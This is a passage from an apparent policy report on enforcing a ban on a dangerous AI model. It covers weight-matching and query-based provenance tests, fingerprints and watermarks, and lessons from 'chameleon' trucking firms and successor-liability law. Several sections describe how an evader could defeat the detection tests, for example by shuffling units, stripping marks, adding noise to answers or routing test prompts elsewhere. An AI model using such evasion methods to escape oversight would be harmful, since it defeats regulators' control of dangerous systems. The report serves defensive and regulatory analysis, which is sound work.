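An evader could easily defeat this first method by shuffling the units after fine-tuning M, which destroys their order. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case, based on activations, the signals that units produce while the model processes text. In many language models, each unit multiplies two signals together. An evader who shuffles one set of signals apparently has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The investigator runs the same text through both models, matches their units separately using each set of signals, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They should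 agree if the models are related, even after a shuffle.

The second test also identified all 69 related pairs, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. It also worked on models of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to make a smaller model. The link was still clear in all 32 attempts to fool the test by replacing one part of a variant with a newly trained part. An evader who replaced many parts at once might do better, though that would cost more and might damage the model.

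Neither test can show whether a model was derived from M or only shares an ancestor with it. Suppose Firm A had made M by fine-tuning a public model. Every other model built on that public model would look related to M, even if it was not derived from M. An investigator would also have to compare the suspect model with the public model, and probably look at training records.

Both tests also require the weights of M and of the suspect model. A regulator could get M's weights from Firm A or from a sealed copy. The suspect model's weights are easy to get if they are on a download site, but if the model runs on a private server, the regulator needs the legal power to demand them.

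### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also mark a model with a fingerprint before it leaves their control, by training it on a secret random string. An investigator who knows the string can later send a suspect model the beginning and check whether it produces the rest. This test works through an ordinary online service, and some fingerprints survive fine-tuning.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's answers that a person with the key can detect. The developer's software creates it by slightly favouring some words over others as it picks each word, so somebody running a copy of the weights can leave that step out. Zhu and colleagues mention research in which models learned to produce watermarked text without this software, but the models lost this ability after further fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues conclude that both kinds of mark are harder to maintain in open-weight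 models than in a service the developer controls.

Marks could still be useful against careless evaders such as the bank, which may not know that M contains one. A mark has to be added before the model is copied, so a regulator cannot order one for a copy that has already escaped. If an investigator finds no mark, the model may still be a variant, because its holder could have removed the mark.

### Testing a model through its answers

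Firm B would probably offer M only as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers.

The investigator sends the same short, random prompts to M and to the suspect, and records the first token of each answer. The prompts must not have an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model would answer "be". The investigator also sends the prompts to control models that are similar in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test links the suspect to M only if it agrees with M significantly more often than with any of the controls.

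Suppose that unrelated models agree with M on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees on 52%. The standard error, which measures how much such a percentage varies by luck, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points

The 12-point gap is nearly eight standard errors, so random choice of prompts would produce a gap this large far less often than once in a trillion tries.

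But two companies' models may also agree unusually often for innocent reasons, such as being trained on much of the same text or built for the same job. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' collections, the most similar pair of base models agreed on 64% of 1,000 prompts. The suspect's 52% therefore means little until the investigator has compared it with the most similar controls. If one of those agreed with the suspect 51% of the time, the 52% would not support a case against it.

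The researchers tested over 600 models from Hugging Face. Using 3,000 prompts per model, they identified 80–90% of the models derived from another, and 90–95% of the links they reported were correct. In those trials, the test had to pick the parent from a list. A regulator would start with one suspected parent, M, and in that easier setting nearly all the reported links were correct.

Using more prompts did not always help, because it uncovered more resemblances unrelated to descent as well as more real descendants. The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the links in the more varied collection were correct. An investigator examining a medical model would need other medical models as controls.

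The results may not carry over to a model like M. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and M has 250 times as many. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Firm B could add noise to its answers, or recognise the odd prompts and pass them to a different model. An investigator could make this harder by sending fewer prompts, since 500 prompts on which models tend to disagree worked about as well in the study as 3,000 random ones.

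A newer method handles models with several ancestors, such as merged models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly finds a candidate unusually similar to the suspect and moves it from the pool to a list, until no remaining candidate stands out. The finished list includes all the true relatives with a probability that the investigator sets in advance. This guards against missing an ancestor, but a regulator about to accuse someone would want a guarantee that unrelated models rarely get onto the list.

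Other tests check whether a service is running exactly the model it claims to run. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a standard statistical problem of checking whether answers from the official model and answers from the service could plausibly come from the same source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to three "shadow" services, unofficial sellers of access to well-known models. On two sets of test questions, one seller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models.

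These tests would catch Firm B if it sold an unaltered M under another name, but not if it sold a fine-tuned M, whose answers would differ from the original's. They would be more useful after a settlement like the one that brought Fable back. If a regulator had approved only the repaired version of a model, the regulator could check from outside the company whether it was still serving that version. Passing would not prove that it was, since the tests cover only the prompts the investigator sent.

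### Searching a whole site

A regulator is much more likely to make a wrong accusation when it searches a whole site than when it tests one suspect. Suppose it screens 100,000 models, 20 of which derive from M, with a test that finds 85% of real variants and wrongly flags one in 10,000 unrelated models. On average, it would flag 17 real variants and about 10 unrelated models.

Wrongly flagged: 99,980 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10

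Correctly flagged: 20 × 0.85 = 17

Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the regulator would get 27 names, of which 10, more than a third, would be wrongly accused. With the 5% error rate that scientists often accept, there would be about 5,000 wrong accusations.

The same result means much more if there was already good reason to suspect the company. If a former employee's tip had made it as likely as not that Firm B was running M, a positive result would raise the odds to 8,500 to 1. This assumes Firm B's model does not resemble M for an innocent reason, such as similar training data.

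A search of this size is plausible, since one image-model site alone had over 34,000 models under its "Celebrity" tag. It makes sense to use the query test only to draw up a list, then compare the weights of the 27 flagged models with those of the banned model. This comparison should clear nearly all of the 10 innocent ones.

### Why distillation is harder to prove

Firm B can train a new model on M's answers, starting from its own random weights. The weight tests will then find no link to M. Zhu and colleagues count such distilled models as independent by definition, because their tests look only for a shared starting point. A query test might do better, since the new model learned to imitate M. But Nikolić and colleagues designed their query test for fine-tuning and similar changes, and a model that learned only M's hacking skills might not resemble M on random prompts.

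Even a strong resemblance would be hard to interpret. People post AI answers all over the web, so a developer may train on some of M's answers without knowing it. The European Commission acknowledges a similar problem. It lets developers leave out the computing power used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data when they calculate a model's training compute, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

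Developers may also leave out the computing power used to train the teacher when they add up the student's total. A student could therefore have much of M's ability and still be well below the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes a model belongs in the most capable class. The Commission can decide to put a model below that threshold in the class, but would have to justify doing so.

Distillation also makes it harder to say what legally counts as a copy, because Firm B copied none of M's weights and bought M's answers from Firm A. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a court would have to decide whether a model was trained "in substantial part" on M's outputs. If a tenth of the training text came from M but supplied nearly all of the model's hacking ability, the court could defend either answer.

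The best evidence of distillation would probably come from records. Firm A's logs might contain millions of requests from one customer on a narrow range of subjects, and Firm B's training files might contain the answers. A watermark in M's answers could also help if Firm B's model had learned it, at least until Firm B fine-tuned the model again. Without such evidence, the regulator would have to show that Firm B's model is dangerous in itself, regardless of whether it came from M.

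### Who should have to prove what

The European Commission's guidelines contain a rule on the burden of proof that could be adapted for variants. A model that passes 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong to the most capable class, and a provider that disagrees has to supply the evidence. The Commission then considers whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The provider's duties continue in the meantime, and it cannot avoid them by citing its safeguards. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond.

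The authority should first have to prove that a model descends from the banned model, M. It would be unfair to make every developer prove that its model did not come from M, because many build on other people's models and may have no records of how those were trained. Once the authority has proved descent, it is reasonable to make the holder show that the dangerous ability is gone, because the holder chose to build on M and knows what it did to the model. Removable filters around the model should not count, as under the Commission's rule.

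This would be hard on small developers. A hobbyist who fine-tuned M to write recipes before the ban could not afford a professional test for hacking ability. The authority could run the test itself, or exempt whole categories, such as models cut down to a small fraction of M's size. Otherwise most hobbyists would probably delete harmless models or ignore the order.

The proof an authority needs should depend on the action it wants to take. A positive query test should be enough to demand a company's weights and training records, because an innocent company loses little by handing them over in confidence. To suspend a service for a few weeks, the authority should have a query test with well-chosen controls and some separate evidence, such as a record of the sale. A permanent ban or a large fine should require a match between the weights and a check that the two models do not merely share an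 ancestor.

A company might refuse to hand over its weights to keep the evidence against it weak. The law should therefore punish refusal separately, as the AI Act does, or let a court treat it as a sign that the weights would match. Criminal penalties need more evidence than any of these tests can provide, because even a p-value of almost zero shows only that two models are related. Firm B's managers may have bought the model from someone who lied about where it came from.

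## How have regulators dealt with companies that close and reopen under a new name?

A ban on the AI system M does little good if the people behind Firm A can close it and go on selling M through Firm B. Regulators in other industries have faced this problem for decades. Their experience, especially in American trucking, suggests that it is easier to check a new company before it starts work than to prove afterwards that it is a continuation of an old one. But most of their methods track the people who ran the old company, so they would often catch a Firm B set up by Firm A's managers but would usually miss an independent company that bought M.

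### How a phoenix company works

The owners of a limited company do not normally have to pay its debts themselves. This encourages people to start businesses, but it also makes phoenix companies possible. Suppose a company owes £1 million and has equipment and contracts worth £400,000. Its directors set up a second company, sell it everything for £10,000 and let the first one collapse. The creditors get far less than they would have done from a sale at a fair price:

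Fair price: £400,000 ÷ £1,000,000 = 40p for each pound owed

Phoenix price: £10,000 ÷ £1,000,000 = 1p for each pound owed

The new company keeps the same staff and customers. Unpaid fines stay with the old company, and so does its bad safety record unless a regulator can link the two.

Directors can also buy back a failed business honestly. They may be the only people who want it, and a quick sale can save jobs and raise more money than auctioning its equipment. In an honest rescue, the new company pays a fair price, creditors can find out who is buying, and an independent insolvency practitioner usually handles the sale.

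This distinction protects creditors but does little for a regulator that wants M switched off. If Firm A's directors bought the weights through Firm B at full market price, the creditors would have no grounds for complaint, but M would still be running.

### Names, prices and directors

British law restricts the reuse of a failed company's name. Section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 applies to anyone who was a director in the 12 months before a company went into insolvent liquidation, the process of selling off a company that cannot pay its debts. For five years, that person may not help run a business with the same name, or one similar enough to suggest a connection. Breaking this rule is a crime, and Section 217 makes the offender personally liable for debts the new company takes on while they are involved in running it. A manager who knowingly acts on the offender's instructions is liable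 in the same way.

A court can give permission to reuse a name. People who buy the whole business from an insolvency practitioner and notify the creditors can reuse it without that permission, which allows honest rescues.

Firm B could avoid section 216 by choosing a new name, which it would probably want to do anyway if M had become notorious. The section also applies only after an insolvent liquidation. Firm A might have plenty of money when it receives the order, and could sell M and close without debts.

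Disqualification is harder to avoid because it applies to the person, whichever company they try to run. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, British courts can ban an unfit director of an insolvent company from running companies for between two and 15 years. Directors used to be able to make an investigation much less likely by having the company dissolved, which removes it from the register without a liquidation, because investigators generally had to get it restored to the register first. An Act of December 2021 let them investigate the directors of dissolved companies without doing this, even if the company was dissolved before the Act.

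Australia's 2020 reform deals with the sale itself through the new concept of a "creditor-defeating disposition". This is roughly a transfer of company property for less than its market value, or less than the best price reasonably obtainable, that keeps the property from creditors when the company is wound up. A court can undo the transfer, and the corporate regulator can order the recipient to return the property.

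Undoing the sale of M would be much less effective than undoing the sale of a crane, because Firm B could return the file and keep a copy. If Firm B gave up every copy, M would go to Firm A's liquidator, who has to raise money for the creditors and might sell it to the highest bidder. An order against M would therefore have to bind the liquidator too.

Australia gives each director a permanent identity number after verifying who they are. Investigators can use it to find all the companies a person has run, even if the person has changed address or spelled their name in different ways. The number doesn't reveal who really controls a company when someone else, such as a relative, is registered as the director.

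### Trucks and buses with new numbers

An American truck or bus company that operates across state lines must register for a number from the Department of Transportation. Its inspections, crashes and fines go on the record attached to that number. A company with a bad record can close, register again and start with a clean record. The industry calls such companies chameleon carriers or reincarnated carriers.

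In August 2008, 17 passengers died when a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas. The bus company was a "chameleon" carrier, one that had reopened under a new name after the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates the industry, ordered its predecessor off the road two months earlier. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that a banned carrier could apply online with the same name, address, telephone number and officers as before, and FMCSA had no process for detecting this.

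Some reopened companies did little to hide their past. In 2009 GAO identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations. One in California operated from a shop that had the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter. The old company had failed to pay a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. In June 2009 FMCSA put the new company out of service too, again for not paying a fine.

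After the Sherman crash FMCSA began to vet every application from bus companies that carry paying passengers, and from April 2009 it vetted household movers too. Software compared each application with the records of carriers that had performed badly, and a team of six specialists then investigated the applicant. These were the results up to May 2011:

| Outcome | Bus companies | Movers | Total | Share |
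|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,075 | 1,173 | 3,248 | 56% |
| Rejected | 657 | 751 | 1,408 | 24% |
| Withdrew | 43 | 551 | 594 | 10% |
| Switched to a freight application | Not applicable | 527 | 527 | 9% |

FMCSA turned down nearly a quarter of the applicants, but nobody knows how many of these were chameleons. Some had not answered the agency's questions, and others had poor safety records. FMCSA did not vet freight companies, and its officials suspected that some of the 527 movers who switched to freight did so for that reason. If an AI regulator vetted only companies selling chatbots, applicants might similarly start describing their products as something else.

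### Why it is easier to check at the start

A carrier applying for permission to operate has to satisfy the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which can refuse the application if the carrier cannot explain why its telephone number matches a banned company's. Once the carrier has permission, FMCSA has to prove that the carrier is a chameleon, meaning an earlier company reopened under a new name. The carrier can keep operating while the case continues.

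These cases often took weeks, but some took months or years. They slowed after a 2010 decision left it unclear whether federal or state law determined when a new carrier can be held responsible for an old one. Officials in FMCSA's southern office told GAO that cases that used to take three to six weeks now took six to 12 months. The agency could pursue only the most serious ones.

The penalties were also small. A first violation for evading the regulations brought a fine of only $200 to $500, when applying for permission to operate cost $300. FMCSA wanted higher fines but was cautious because a large enough fine would give a carrier a reason to close and reopen under a new name to avoid paying it. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day has the same problem, because a huge penalty makes abandoning the company more attractive unless some of the penalty also falls on the people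 who run it.

### Matching plus motive

FMCSA vetted only bus companies and movers, which made up about 2% of new applicants in 2010. GAO wanted to show that it could screen the rest without hiring many more people, so it developed a method with two conditions:

1. The new applicant's details had to match those of an existing or former carrier closely enough. The details included names, addresses and telephone numbers.
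2. The earlier carrier had to have a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy.

The second condition, that the earlier carrier had a bad record to escape, considerably affected which applicants GAO counted. GAO did not count a 2008 applicant that matched an earlier carrier on six details, including its address, officer and tax number, because the earlier carrier had no such record. People also re-register for ordinary reasons such as a divorce, a death in the family or a move. GAO did count a 2009 applicant that matched on only three details, because the earlier carrier had been in a crash and was under an order to stop.

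GAO found 1,136 suspects among 2010 applicants, up from 759 in 2005. Most of the increase came from growth in the industry, since the suspects' share of all applicants rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

GAO did not investigate whether any of the 1,136 really were chameleons, but one of its checks allows a rough guess. Old carriers with a motive were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as old carriers without one. If carriers with bad records have innocent reasons to re-register as often as everyone else, about half of the matches in the suspect group would be innocent:

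1,136 ÷ 2 = 568

A list on which half the companies are guilty is very useful for deciding which ones to investigate, but far too unreliable to justify banning anyone. A regulator searching a download site for variants of M would have the same problem.

The suspects were also more likely than other new applicants to have serious crashes. Of the 5,640 suspects who applied between 2005 and 2010, 996 (18%) were later in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of the other 320,597 applicants. Part of that gap may exist because GAO did not exclude companies that registered but never operated. If the suspects were more likely to be running trucks, they would have had more crashes even with equally good drivers. Still, a threefold difference is large, and the suspects were also about three times as likely to be fined for safety violations.

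Despite this, FMCSA put a smaller share of the suspects out of service (7%) than of the other applicants (11%). GAO gives no reason for the difference.

GAO estimated that the screening would require only two or three more people. Six specialists were vetting about 175 applicants a month, and adding the suspicious freight companies would have meant another 74. According to GAO's follow-up, FMCSA began testing the method in June 2013 and extended vetting to all new applicants, including freight companies, in February 2016.

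### How FMCSA proves that two companies are one

About a month after GAO's report, FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) created a procedure for ordering chameleon carriers that were already operating to stop, and for merging their records with their predecessors'. It also made clear that a carrier cannot avoid admitting a violation by paying the whole fine.

The test is in section 386.73 of the federal transport regulations, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§386.73 Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024). FMCSA has to find that somebody ran a carrier, or tried to, under a new identity or through an affiliate in order to avoid an order, a penalty or a bad record. It can consider a long list of factors, including:

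- why someone created the new company, and whether the dates fit the old one's closure
- what the new company paid for the old one's assets
- whether the two share owners, managers, drivers or other staff
- whether they use the same addresses, telephone numbers, vehicles or insurance
- whether they serve the same customers and advertise in the same way

None of these factors is decisive alone. A company can change its name and telephone number in an afternoon, but if it also had to replace its drivers, vehicles and customers, it would be building a new business and would gain little by evading the order.

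A related rule covers carriers whose permission to operate FMCSA wants to suspend or revoke. According to the text published by J. J. Keller, two companies count as one reincarnated business if there is "substantial continuity" between them, and as affiliates if they have common owners, managers or control, or a "common familial relationship". The family criterion addresses GAO's earlier finding that suspected chameleons could name a husband or wife as the new company's officer, which made some cases very hard to prove.

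In its 2014 rule on revoking carriers' permission to operate, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration wrote that only a small number of carriers each year tried to hide a bad record by applying again. It called revocation a significant penalty but thought it appropriate for carriers that did this deliberately.

Merging the two companies' records is less drastic than shutting the new company down, but it may do more good in ordinary cases. The new company can stay open, and the next inspector sees the old company's record as well. Under a similar rule for AI, Firm B would inherit the record of every incident involving M at Firm A, along with any safety commitments Firm A had made to the government.

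### The problem in 2026

These powers have not solved the problem. When the Department of Transportation launched a new registration system, Motus, in May 2026, it described the old one as alarmingly easy to cheat. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) states that an applicant needed only an email, a name and a physical address. It cites an estimate of several thousand suspicious registration numbers linked to fraudulent carriers. The department was promoting the replacement, so it had reason to make the old system look bad, but the weakness is real. Matching compares the details that applicants supply, so it will miss a chameleon carrier that invents new ones.

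Motus therefore requires applicants to prove their identity with a government identity document and a facial scan, and an outside service confirms that the business exists. Trucking Dive reports that FMCSA is also restoring enforcement of the rule that a carrier must have a genuine principal place of business. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to verify locations and complained about "200 DOT numbers going to a P.O. Box" (Overdrive, *FMCSA announces rapid actions to shut down ‘chameleon carriers’*).

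It is too early to know whether Motus reduces the number of chameleons, and its launch has had problems. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that by September the agency had stopped penalising carriers for missing the updates required every two years while it stabilised the system, and was warning them about fake websites that imitated Motus.

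Prosecutions remain few. The Department of Transportation's watchdog referred 20 cases involving truck and bus companies for prosecution in six months (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*). Reincarnated companies were only one of the issues, alongside falsified inspection records and fraudulent registrations.

*Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compares two further bills that Congress is considering. The SAFE Act would order FMCSA to develop an automated tool for detecting chameleon applications. It would also require a national study of chameleon carriers (U.S. Congress, *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act*). GAO pointed out in 2012 that FMCSA did not know how many chameleons there were, and Congress is still seeking that information.

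FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) reports that the act would let the Transportation Secretary immediately deactivate certain registration numbers. This would make it quicker to stop a chameleon carrier after it registers. An honest company that FMCSA matched by mistake could lose its business in a day, so it would need a quick way to appeal.

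The SAFE Act's sponsor, Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, links it to a crash in Indiana in February 2026 that killed four people. Her *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers* cites reports that the truck belonged to a network of carriers with several identities and a combined 439 out-of-service orders and 91 crashes. Such a record looks much less alarming when it is split among several identities.

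### Robocalls, coal mines and exports

Telephone regulators have an advantage over FMCSA because a phone company cannot work without other phone companies. In August 2023 the US Federal Communications Commission warned that One Owl Telecom, which it suspected of carrying illegal automated calls, was the third in a line of companies run by the same people, after Illum Telecommunication and One Eye. The commission had already ordered American phone companies to block One Eye's calls, and it now warned that they might have to block One Owl's as well. Blocking would not require One Owl's cooperation, but the commission had to begin a new case when the name changed.

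A public AI service depends on other companies too, such as hosts and payment firms, but each would be easier to replace than the whole telephone network. A bank that runs M on its own servers might not depend on any other company.

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a U.S. coal company cannot get a permit for a new mine while another mine it owns or controls has an uncorrected violation. Officials check applicants against a national database, the Applicant/Violator System, which records who owns and controls mining companies. The block ends when the company fixes the violation or shows that it is doing so. A company that wants to open new mines therefore has a reason to repair the old site, even if the fine for leaving it alone is small.

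The coal rule has a gap that phoenix companies can use. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that regulators could block a permit over violations at mines the applicant owns or controls, but not over violations by the applicant's owners. An owner can therefore often leave a damaged site in one company and apply for a permit through another that owns nothing. To prevent this, a permit block for AI would have to consider the owners' record as well as the applicant's.

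Export controls deal with new companies differently, based on shares of ownership. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, keeps lists of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. A listed company might get round this by ordering through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed ones own 50% or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate", in the words of Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Firm B would be covered if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 20%, but not if the second owned 19%.

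The Affiliates Rule made exporters do much of the work of checking who owned their customers. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter who knew that a customer had a listed owner, but could not find out how large the owner's share was, had to get a licence. A hidden ownership structure, which normally helps the company that hides it, therefore blocked the sale unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved it.

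BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it, as part of a trade deal with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, the lists cover only the named organisations and parts of them that are not legally separate, such as branches, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A listed company can once again use a subsidiary to avoid the restrictions. A government could also drop a similar rule for AI companies in a trade negotiation that had nothing to do with AI safety.

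### Would these rules catch Firm B?

The table shows how each rule would apply if an AI law copied it and a regulator had issued an order against Firm A. Firm A's managers might run Firm B openly or secretly through a relative, or an unconnected buyer might own Firm B.

| Rule | Managers run Firm B openly | Managers hide behind a relative | Independent buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reused names | Caught if the names are similar | Caught if the names are similar and their role comes out | Escapes |
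| Undoing cheap sales | Caught if the price was too low | Caught if the price was too low | Escapes by paying a fair price |
| Verified identity of directors | Link visible | Link hidden | No link to find |
| Disqualification | Caught | Caught if their role comes out | Escapes |
| Trucking factor test | Caught | Probably caught | Probably escapes |
| Coal permit block | Escapes unless Firm B owns or controls Firm A | Escapes | Escapes |
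| 50% ownership rule | Caught if Firm A owns at least half | Escapes if the shares are in the relative's name | Escapes |

The factor test does best because it does not rely on any single fact. It would be easy to adapt, since an AI regulator could look for shared engineers, cloud accounts and web domains instead of drivers, vehicles and telephone numbers. If most of Firm A's customers moved to Firm B in the same week, that would be strong evidence too. However, collecting all this evidence would take time, and M would still be available in the meantime.

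Verifying directors' identities places little burden on an honest company and makes the other rules work better, because a disqualified director can otherwise reappear under a slightly different name. Verification does not expose a front man with a genuine passport, so the regulator would still need evidence about who gives the instructions.

Sanctions on individuals would probably deter Firm A's senior staff, who have careers and reputations to protect. The FTC used this approach when it bound Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive as well as the company. But a ban on the original developers does not stop others from using the weights. Even if every engineer at Firm A obeyed the ban, Firm B could hire others, because running a frontier model takes far fewer rare skills than building one.

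An independent buyer escapes nearly all of these rules, and the reason goes beyond gaps in the drafting. In trucking, the danger comes mostly from the people who run the company, who skip repairs or let exhausted drivers work. If a good company buys their trucks and maintains them properly, the trucks stop being dangerous and the regulator has no reason to object. FMCSA treats a shared vehicle as weak evidence that a new carrier is an old one reopened, because new carriers often buy used vehicles. The order against M, by contrast, exists because of what the model can do, and M stays dangerous under new management, at least until someone changes it. For an AI regulator, a match between Firm B's weights and M's would therefore matter more than the two firms having the same directors.

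Trucking has a small programme that checks the truck as well as the company. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives states grants to check a truck's identification number and its operator's safety status before registering the truck. An equivalent for AI would test a model's weights against a list of banned models before anyone could sell access to the model. The tests for detecting fine-tuned copies could do this well if the applicant handed over the weights.

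### No permit and no depot

A regulator can refuse a reopened company permission to operate only if the company has to apply for it. FMCSA can withhold permission from a bus company, and a coal company needs a permit before it digs. In the United States, Firm B needs no licence to run a model, so it never has to show its directors' passports or submit its weights. The MONITOR Act would create such a requirement, but only for advanced models. Without a permit requirement, the regulator has to find Firm B itself and then carry the burden of proof, a process that FMCSA found very slow.

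A permit requirement is also easier to enforce on trucks because they are visible. Officials carried out about 3.6 million roadside inspections in fiscal year 2010. Inspectors sometimes caught chameleons by accident, such as by noticing another company's number under fresh paint. One Florida inspector became suspicious of a truck whose company name was written in marker pen on cardboard. An investigator can send test prompts to a public AI service, but would not come across M by chance if a bank ran it on a server for its own staff. Firm B would also barely need a place of business, because its managers could work from home and rent computers in another country.

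A carrier that sells its trucks no longer has them, so the old company usually has to stop before the new one can start, and investigators can use the timing as a clue. But because Firm A can sell a copy of M and keep the original, it might stay in business, obey the order in full and appear to have no connection with Firm B, which opened months earlier with the same weights.

An AI regulator could have far fewer applicants to investigate than FMCSA, which had about 66,000 new ones in 2010, most of them small, and could not investigate them all. Far fewer companies can afford to serve a model of M's size to the public. If a law required approval only for very capable models, a small team could look closely at every newcomer, including where its weights came from. That advantage would shrink as capable models became cheaper to run and more companies entered the market.

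## When does a sanction follow a business to a new owner?

In the United States, a company that buys another company's assets usually doesn't inherit its fines or legal duties. Alongside the statutes against phoenix companies, judges have made exceptions for buyers that in substance carry on the seller's business. These would probably apply if Firm A's owners moved everything to Firm B, but not if an unconnected buyer acquired M's weights. European competition law goes further, but liability there also mostly follows the business. Most of these rules determine who pays for past harm, but a regulator who wants M switched off mainly needs to know whether the new owner must stop running it.

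### The default rule and its four exceptions

If a buyer takes over a company by buying its shares, the company still exists and owes whatever it owed before. If the buyer buys only the assets, such as machines, customer lists or model weights, the debts normally stay with the seller, which has the purchase money to pay them.

Justice Wright (1977), in *Ray v. Alad Corp*, a decision of the California Supreme Court, set out four exceptions. The buyer answers for the seller's debts if:

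- it agreed to take them on, expressly or by implication
- the deal amounts to a merger of the two companies, often called a de facto merger
- the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller
- the purpose of the sale was to escape the seller's debts by fraud.

A buyer's agreement to take on a seller's debts may cover very little. In the Alad case, the buyer of a ladder factory had agreed only to pay for materials already on order and to complete customers' unfinished orders, not to pay people hurt by ladders made before the sale.

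A de facto merger has four elements, which Justice Williams (1976), in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co*, took from earlier cases. The business continues with the same managers, staff, premises and assets. The buyer pays in its own shares, so the seller's shareholders become part-owners of the buyer. The seller closes and dissolves as soon as it can. The buyer takes on whatever obligations it needs to keep the business running without a break. Some states don't accept the doctrine. Justice Coleman, dissenting in the same case, pointed out that Delaware's highest court had rejected it in 1963, in a dispute over shareholders' rights, because the state's laws on mergers and on asset sales were independent of each other.

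California courts treat a buyer as a mere continuation of the seller only if the seller got no adequate payment that its unsecured creditors could claim, or if at least one person was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies. Keeping the same staff, products and name is not enough. Courts still disagree about how to apply the exception. New York Appellate Digest's *This Breach of Contract Action Was Based Upon a Lease* (2025) reports that, in a New York case about an unpaid lease, the majority let a claim go ahead against two companies that had bought the tenant's assets, while two judges dissented.

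The usual signs of fraud are a price that is too low and a lack of good faith. Buying assets instead of merging is not fraud in itself, even though it normally leaves the liabilities with the seller. Coleman knew of no court that had called it fraudulent.

### Injuries from products sold before the takeover

The default rule can leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in March 1969. The ladder's maker had sold its business in July 1968 for a little over $207,000 and dissolved about two months later. The buyer kept the factory, the workers and the Alad name, and customers got no notice of any change.

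Wright concluded that none of the four exceptions applied, because the buyer had paid a fair price in cash and the two companies had no owners or officers in common. The court nevertheless let Ray's claim proceed under a new exception, the product-line rule, for three reasons:

1. The takeover had practically destroyed Ray's chance of recovering from the original manufacturer.
2. The buyer had the designs and the experienced staff, so it could estimate the risk from old ladders, insure against it and spread the cost over new customers.
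3. The buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation, so it was fair that it should also bear the burden that came with it.

The year before, Michigan's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Turner*. Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press accident in 1969. The manufacturer, T.W. & C.B. Sheridan, had sold its whole business in 1964 for $6.38 million in cash, renamed itself Nadirehs (Sheridan backwards) and dissolved. The buyer's new subsidiary took the Sheridan name.

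There was no de facto merger under the traditional test because the buyer had paid in cash, not shares. Williams thought this made no sense in an injury case, since Turner's problem was the same however the buyer had paid. Shareholders in a large company also change so often that continuity of ownership may be "more symbolic than real". The court therefore dropped the requirement of payment in shares and kept the other three elements as guidelines. The buyer had also presented itself to the public as the old firm, which the court counted against it. This approach is known as continuity of enterprise.

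The product-line and continuity-of-enterprise rules are both narrow. Stanley (1998), a lawyer at Reed Smith, reported that a California court had just found a buyer liable under the product-line rule for only the second time in more than 20 years. Warner Norcross' *COA says that the mere continuation exception to a successor corporation’s non-liability* (2016) describes Michigan's continuity-of-enterprise rule as a relaxed version of de facto merger for product injuries.

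It is also doubtful whether an online AI model counts as a product under the product-line rule. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (Sills 1999), a landslide had damaged a block of flats, and the owner sued the company that had bought the assets of an engineering firm responsible for certifying the site. The court refused to extend the rule to negligence claims. A person harmed by bad advice from M might face the same objection if the court regarded M as a service. Even if the claim succeeded, the buyer would only owe compensation and could keep M running.

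### Labour law and buyers who knew

Labour law has a wider test, under which a buyer may have to carry out part of an order made against the seller. In 1963 Golden State Bottling, a soft-drinks company in California, dismissed a driver named Kenneth Baker because of his union activities. The National Labor Relations Board ordered the company and its "successors, and assigns" to give him back his job and his lost pay. Golden State still hadn't done so when it sold the business in 1968 to All American Beverages, an unconnected company.

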